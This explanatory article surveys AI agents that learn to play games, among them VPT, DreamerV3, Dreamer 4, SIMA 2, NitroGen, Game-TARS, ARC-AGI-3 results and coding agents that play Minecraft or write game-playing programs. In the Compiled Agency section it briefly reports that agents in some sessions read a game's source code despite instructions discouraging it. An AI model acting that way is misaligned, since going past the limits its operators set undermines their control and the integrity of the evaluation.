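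Reinforcement learning from random parameters earned almost no reward. VPT used the same mouse and keyboard controls as a person, and collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of attacking at each step would do this about once in 10^18 tries.

As with AlphaStar, human data remained useful after the copying stage. Baker and colleagues penalised VPT for drifting from its human-like policy. Without the penalty, it learned to make only the first few items, probably because it lost later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while still practising the earlier ones.

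### DreamerV3: practising in an imagined world

DeepMind's DreamerV3 collected diamonds without any human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe a method that learns a model of the game and practises inside it. The training repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays Minecraft and stores what it observed, did and earned.
2. A world model learns from this stored play. It compresses each observation into a short code, then learns to predict the next code, the reward and whether the attempt will continue.
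3. Starting from a stored moment, the world model generates about 15 imagined steps. As in Gran Turismo, an actor network chooses the actions and a critic estimates later rewards.
4. Training makes the actor favour actions that did well in imagination. The improved actor then returns to the real game.

The return for each imagined step is:

R = r + γ · c · [(1 − λ) · v + λ · R′]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate of later rewards, and R′ is the return calculated for the next imagined step. The number c is 1 if the attempt continues and 0 if it ends, so an action that kills the character earns no later rewards. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95. If r is 0, c is 1, v is 0.5 and R′ is 1, the return is 0.997 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1), or about 0.97.

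Fifteen steps of Minecraft last three-quarters of a second, so the critic has to estimate the rewards that come much later. Even then, a discount factor (γ) of 0.997 reduces a reward 50 seconds away to about 5% of its original value. DreamerV3 had nearer rewards to learn from because it earned one point for each of 12 items, ending with the diamond.

Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's model also learns to reconstruct the screen, so it can improve even when the agent receives no reward. In ablations on a varied set of tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended more on this reconstruction than on predicting rewards and values.

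DreamerV3 had an easier task than VPT. It could craft an item with one action instead of dragging materials around a menu. Modified controls let it break blocks and jump without holding down a key for long. It also received its inventory, health and hunger as numbers, along with a small image of the screen.

Hafner and colleagues trained ten copies of DreamerV3, each for 100 million steps on one graphics chip. Each run equals 58 days of play at 20 steps a second, although the paper gives about 100 days. All ten copies found at least one diamond during training, and none of the other algorithms tested did. But by the end of training, DreamerV3 found diamonds in only 0.4% of attempts, each lasting up to 30 minutes.

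*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm, to the researchers' knowledge, to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a curriculum. This reduced the human help needed, but it does not show that VPT's results are possible without human data, because VPT found diamonds far more often, in less time and with harder controls. VPT's failure to learn from scratch does not contradict DreamerV3's success either, since the two used different controls and learning methods.

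### Dreamer 4: learning without playing the game

Dreamer 4 used human data again but did not practice in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) wanted a method that could also suit robots, which may cause damage while learning.

Researchers trained a world model on 2,541 hours of contractor play that OpenAI had collected for VPT. The agent learned to copy the players and predict rewards, then practised only inside the world model, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied behaviour. This works only if the world model is accurate, so the researchers asked a person to play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. However, the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds.

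Dreamer 4 used a mouse and keyboard and saw only the screen. In 1,000 one-hour attempts, it made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found a diamond 0.7% of the time. It followed a fixed sequence of task prompts, so it did not have to work out the order of tasks itself.

| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | About 70,000 hours of video, plus 1,962 hours of recordings | None | 2,541 hours of recordings |
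| Practice in the game | More than 20 years | 58 days | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified | Mouse and keyboard |
| Information | Screen | Screen, inventory and health data | Screen |
| Guidance | Rewards for items | Rewards for items | Rewards for tasks and a series of prompts |
| Length of attempt | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Attempts with a diamond | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

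The fairest comparison for Dreamer 4 is with VPT before reinforcement learning, because neither had practised in the game and both used the same controls. That version of VPT made sticks in 53% of attempts and rarely got further, while Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90%. The gap is large, although the prompts gave Dreamer 4 some advantage.

Hafner and colleagues say Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than VPT. That figure is based on the 270,000 hours of video OpenAI first collected. OpenAI filtered this to about 70,000 hours before training, so the true ratio is closer to 28 to 1.

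Future versions may need fewer recordings of people's actions. When the researchers gave the world model the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had the actions for every hour. It could learn what Minecraft looks like and how it works from the rest of the video, but that video also showed people playing.

### One agent for many games

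VPT and the Minecraft versions of Dreamer could each play only one game. Another approach is to train a single agent on people playing many games, then test it on a game not in the training data.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built by training Gemini, Google's language model, in ten virtual worlds, including seven commercial games. The training used mostly recordings of people playing, followed by reinforcement learning. The agent follows written instructions such as "gather wood", and it sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, much as Grok 5 would in League of Legends. In the games it had trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human performance, though it was still weak at combat.

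Researchers tested SIMA 2 on two survival games that were new to it, ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once at 26 of 50 types of task, while its predecessor had managed only two. To estimate how hard the games are for a beginner, the researchers recruited people who had never played them. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks. SIMA 2's results approached this level, but people usually learned the basics within two or three tasks, so they would soon have outperformed it.

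ASKA is a better test of generality than Minecraft, because it only came out in 2024 and Gemini had probably learned much less about it from the internet. But general knowledge alone was not enough, since two Gemini models without training on game actions completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games.

SIMA 2 also improved at ASKA without further human recordings. Another Gemini model scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. Its scores on a fixed set of tasks rose until they passed 50, the mark for success, across the whole set. Some matched or beat the scores of human players. This suggests that an agent can learn basic skills from people and then adapt to a new game through practice. The main weakness of the evidence is that the scores came from a language model, which the researchers had adjusted to agree with human judgements,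 rather than from the game.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used a different source of human data to train an agent that learned only by copying human play. Some players show a picture of their controller in the corner of their videos, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. The researchers used software to read these pictures, which gave them 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, labeled with the players' actions. In a test, the software identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames.

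Magne and colleagues tested how well this training transferred by leaving out one game at a time. They then trained both NitroGen and a new network on a limited amount of play from that game. NitroGen's average success rate was 10% higher than the new network's in one game and 25% higher in another, in relative terms (a 10% gain would raise a success rate of 50% to 55%). With 30 hours of play from the second game, the gain was 52% for combat but only 5% for tasks specific to that game. NitroGen had learned some skills that transferred, but it still needed human data from each new game.

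NitroGen also had more time to react than a person, because the games paused while it computed its next actions. It chooses its actions from a single frame, so it can't plan far ahead. It can't follow written instructions either.

Game-TARS, a model that processes text and images, combined the two approaches (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Its training data included over 20,000 hours of game recordings. Some players thought aloud while playing, so the model could learn their reasoning as well as their actions.

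Recordings of play contain long stretches in which nothing changes. A player may hold down the forward key for several seconds, and a network can predict most of these actions by simply repeating the last one. Game-TARS therefore gives each repeated action less weight in training:

weight = (1/2)^(k − 1)

Here k counts how many steps in a row the action has stayed the same. Four steps of walking forward have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the player then jumps, the weight returns to 1, so training gives the most weight to steps where the player changes action.

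ByteDance reports that Game-TARS succeeded about twice as often as the previous best model on Minecraft tasks, and came close to the performance of first-time human players in unseen 3D web games. Its simple mouse and keyboard actions helped because they let the researchers combine recordings from many games. When training data was limited, these actions worked no better than more specialised commands.

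All three systems still depend on human play, but they reduce the need for large collections of recordings from the particular game. They are more general than AlphaStar, but none has shown anything close to its level in a competitive game.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

Language models are trained on so much text about Minecraft that the game is a poor test of how they handle something new. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) created turn-based games that nobody had written guides for. The games have no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. They avoid language and require only basic concepts that people share.

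The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with how many people take. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope, while the benchmark was in development, that the benchmark would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). With the standard setup, the model scored 70.3%.

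The setup, the software that connects a model to a game, can control what the model receives, what information it keeps between turns and how its answers become moves. Changing it made a 30-point difference here, enough to affect which model looks best. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so Astra's perfect score does not show that Astra is the better player.

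Custom software can't explain most of the progress, however, because the best score with the standard setup also rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. These models can now learn an unfamiliar game in few actions, while Atari systems designed to learn quickly still get about two hours of practice. The models start with knowledge from an enormous amount of human text, which the Atari systems don't have.

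### Coding agents that write the player

A language model can also write its own game-playing software. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four coding agents whose one goal was to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents controlled their characters by writing short programs, reading the results and writing more. They wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

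The agents divided the jobs among themselves and solved several problems. One agent searched for the underground room with the portal to the dragon by throwing two magical eyes, which fly towards the room, from different places. It calculated where their paths crossed and came within 43 metres of the room. Later, another agent realised that crystals on tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and found a way to climb up and destroy them.

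This was a much longer task than mining a diamond, but the agents had help that VPT and Dreamer 4 lacked. The Mineflayer library identified nearby blocks exactly for their programs, even behind solid rock, and planned walking routes. It also revealed the dragon's internal state. The agents played on Easy difficulty and had already learned a great deal about Minecraft in training. Faldor and colleagues describe only one run, so they can't say how often the agents would succeed, and they note that playing from the screen with a mouse and keyboard remains much harder.

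The Minecraft agents kept writing programs as they played. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) instead asked coding agents to finish a program before the test. Each agent received a description of a game, a way to interact with it and an empty file. It could experiment with no time limit, and the finished program then played new games without the language model.

The games included StarCraft II, a version of Civilization, and a private roguelike, a type of dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The table gives average success rates for three models:

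| Model | Roguelike | StarCraft II, "elite" AI | StarCraft II, strongest cheating AI | Civilization, one opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0% | 0% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.8% | 59% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 92% | 69% | 100% |

Nobody had published the roguelike, so the agents could not have learned it from human games or guides. They still needed to practise, and without access to the game, the best model's programs succeeded at most 27% of the time. Astra typically took about an hour or less to experiment and write its program. In 30 of 292 roguelike sessions, agents read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, but Huang and Xiao found this gave them no advantage.

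The StarCraft II programs beat stronger built-in opponents than the language-model agents that play the game directly did. They also needed no replays or league of opponents, so the results show a way to write a competent StarCraft player with fewer resources. But the programs read game data instead of the screen, and Huang and Xiao tested them only against the built-in AI, so the results don't show that they play at AlphaStar's level.

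Coding agents can also prepare too narrowly, like Go programs that play only against themselves. Most roguelike agents ran their final tests on levels they had already used. When Huang and Xiao gave new test levels to Fable 5 partway through, its finished programs did better in all nine completed comparisons, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Two other models showed no clear benefit, perhaps because one was already near the maximum score and the other often ignored the new levels.

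The programs are much less general than the models that write them. Astra's programs written for the "elite" level of StarCraft II won at most one game in six against "insane", a harder opponent, although its best program written for the strongest opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. The same model can write programs for StarCraft II, Civilization or a game it has never seen, but each game needs a new one.
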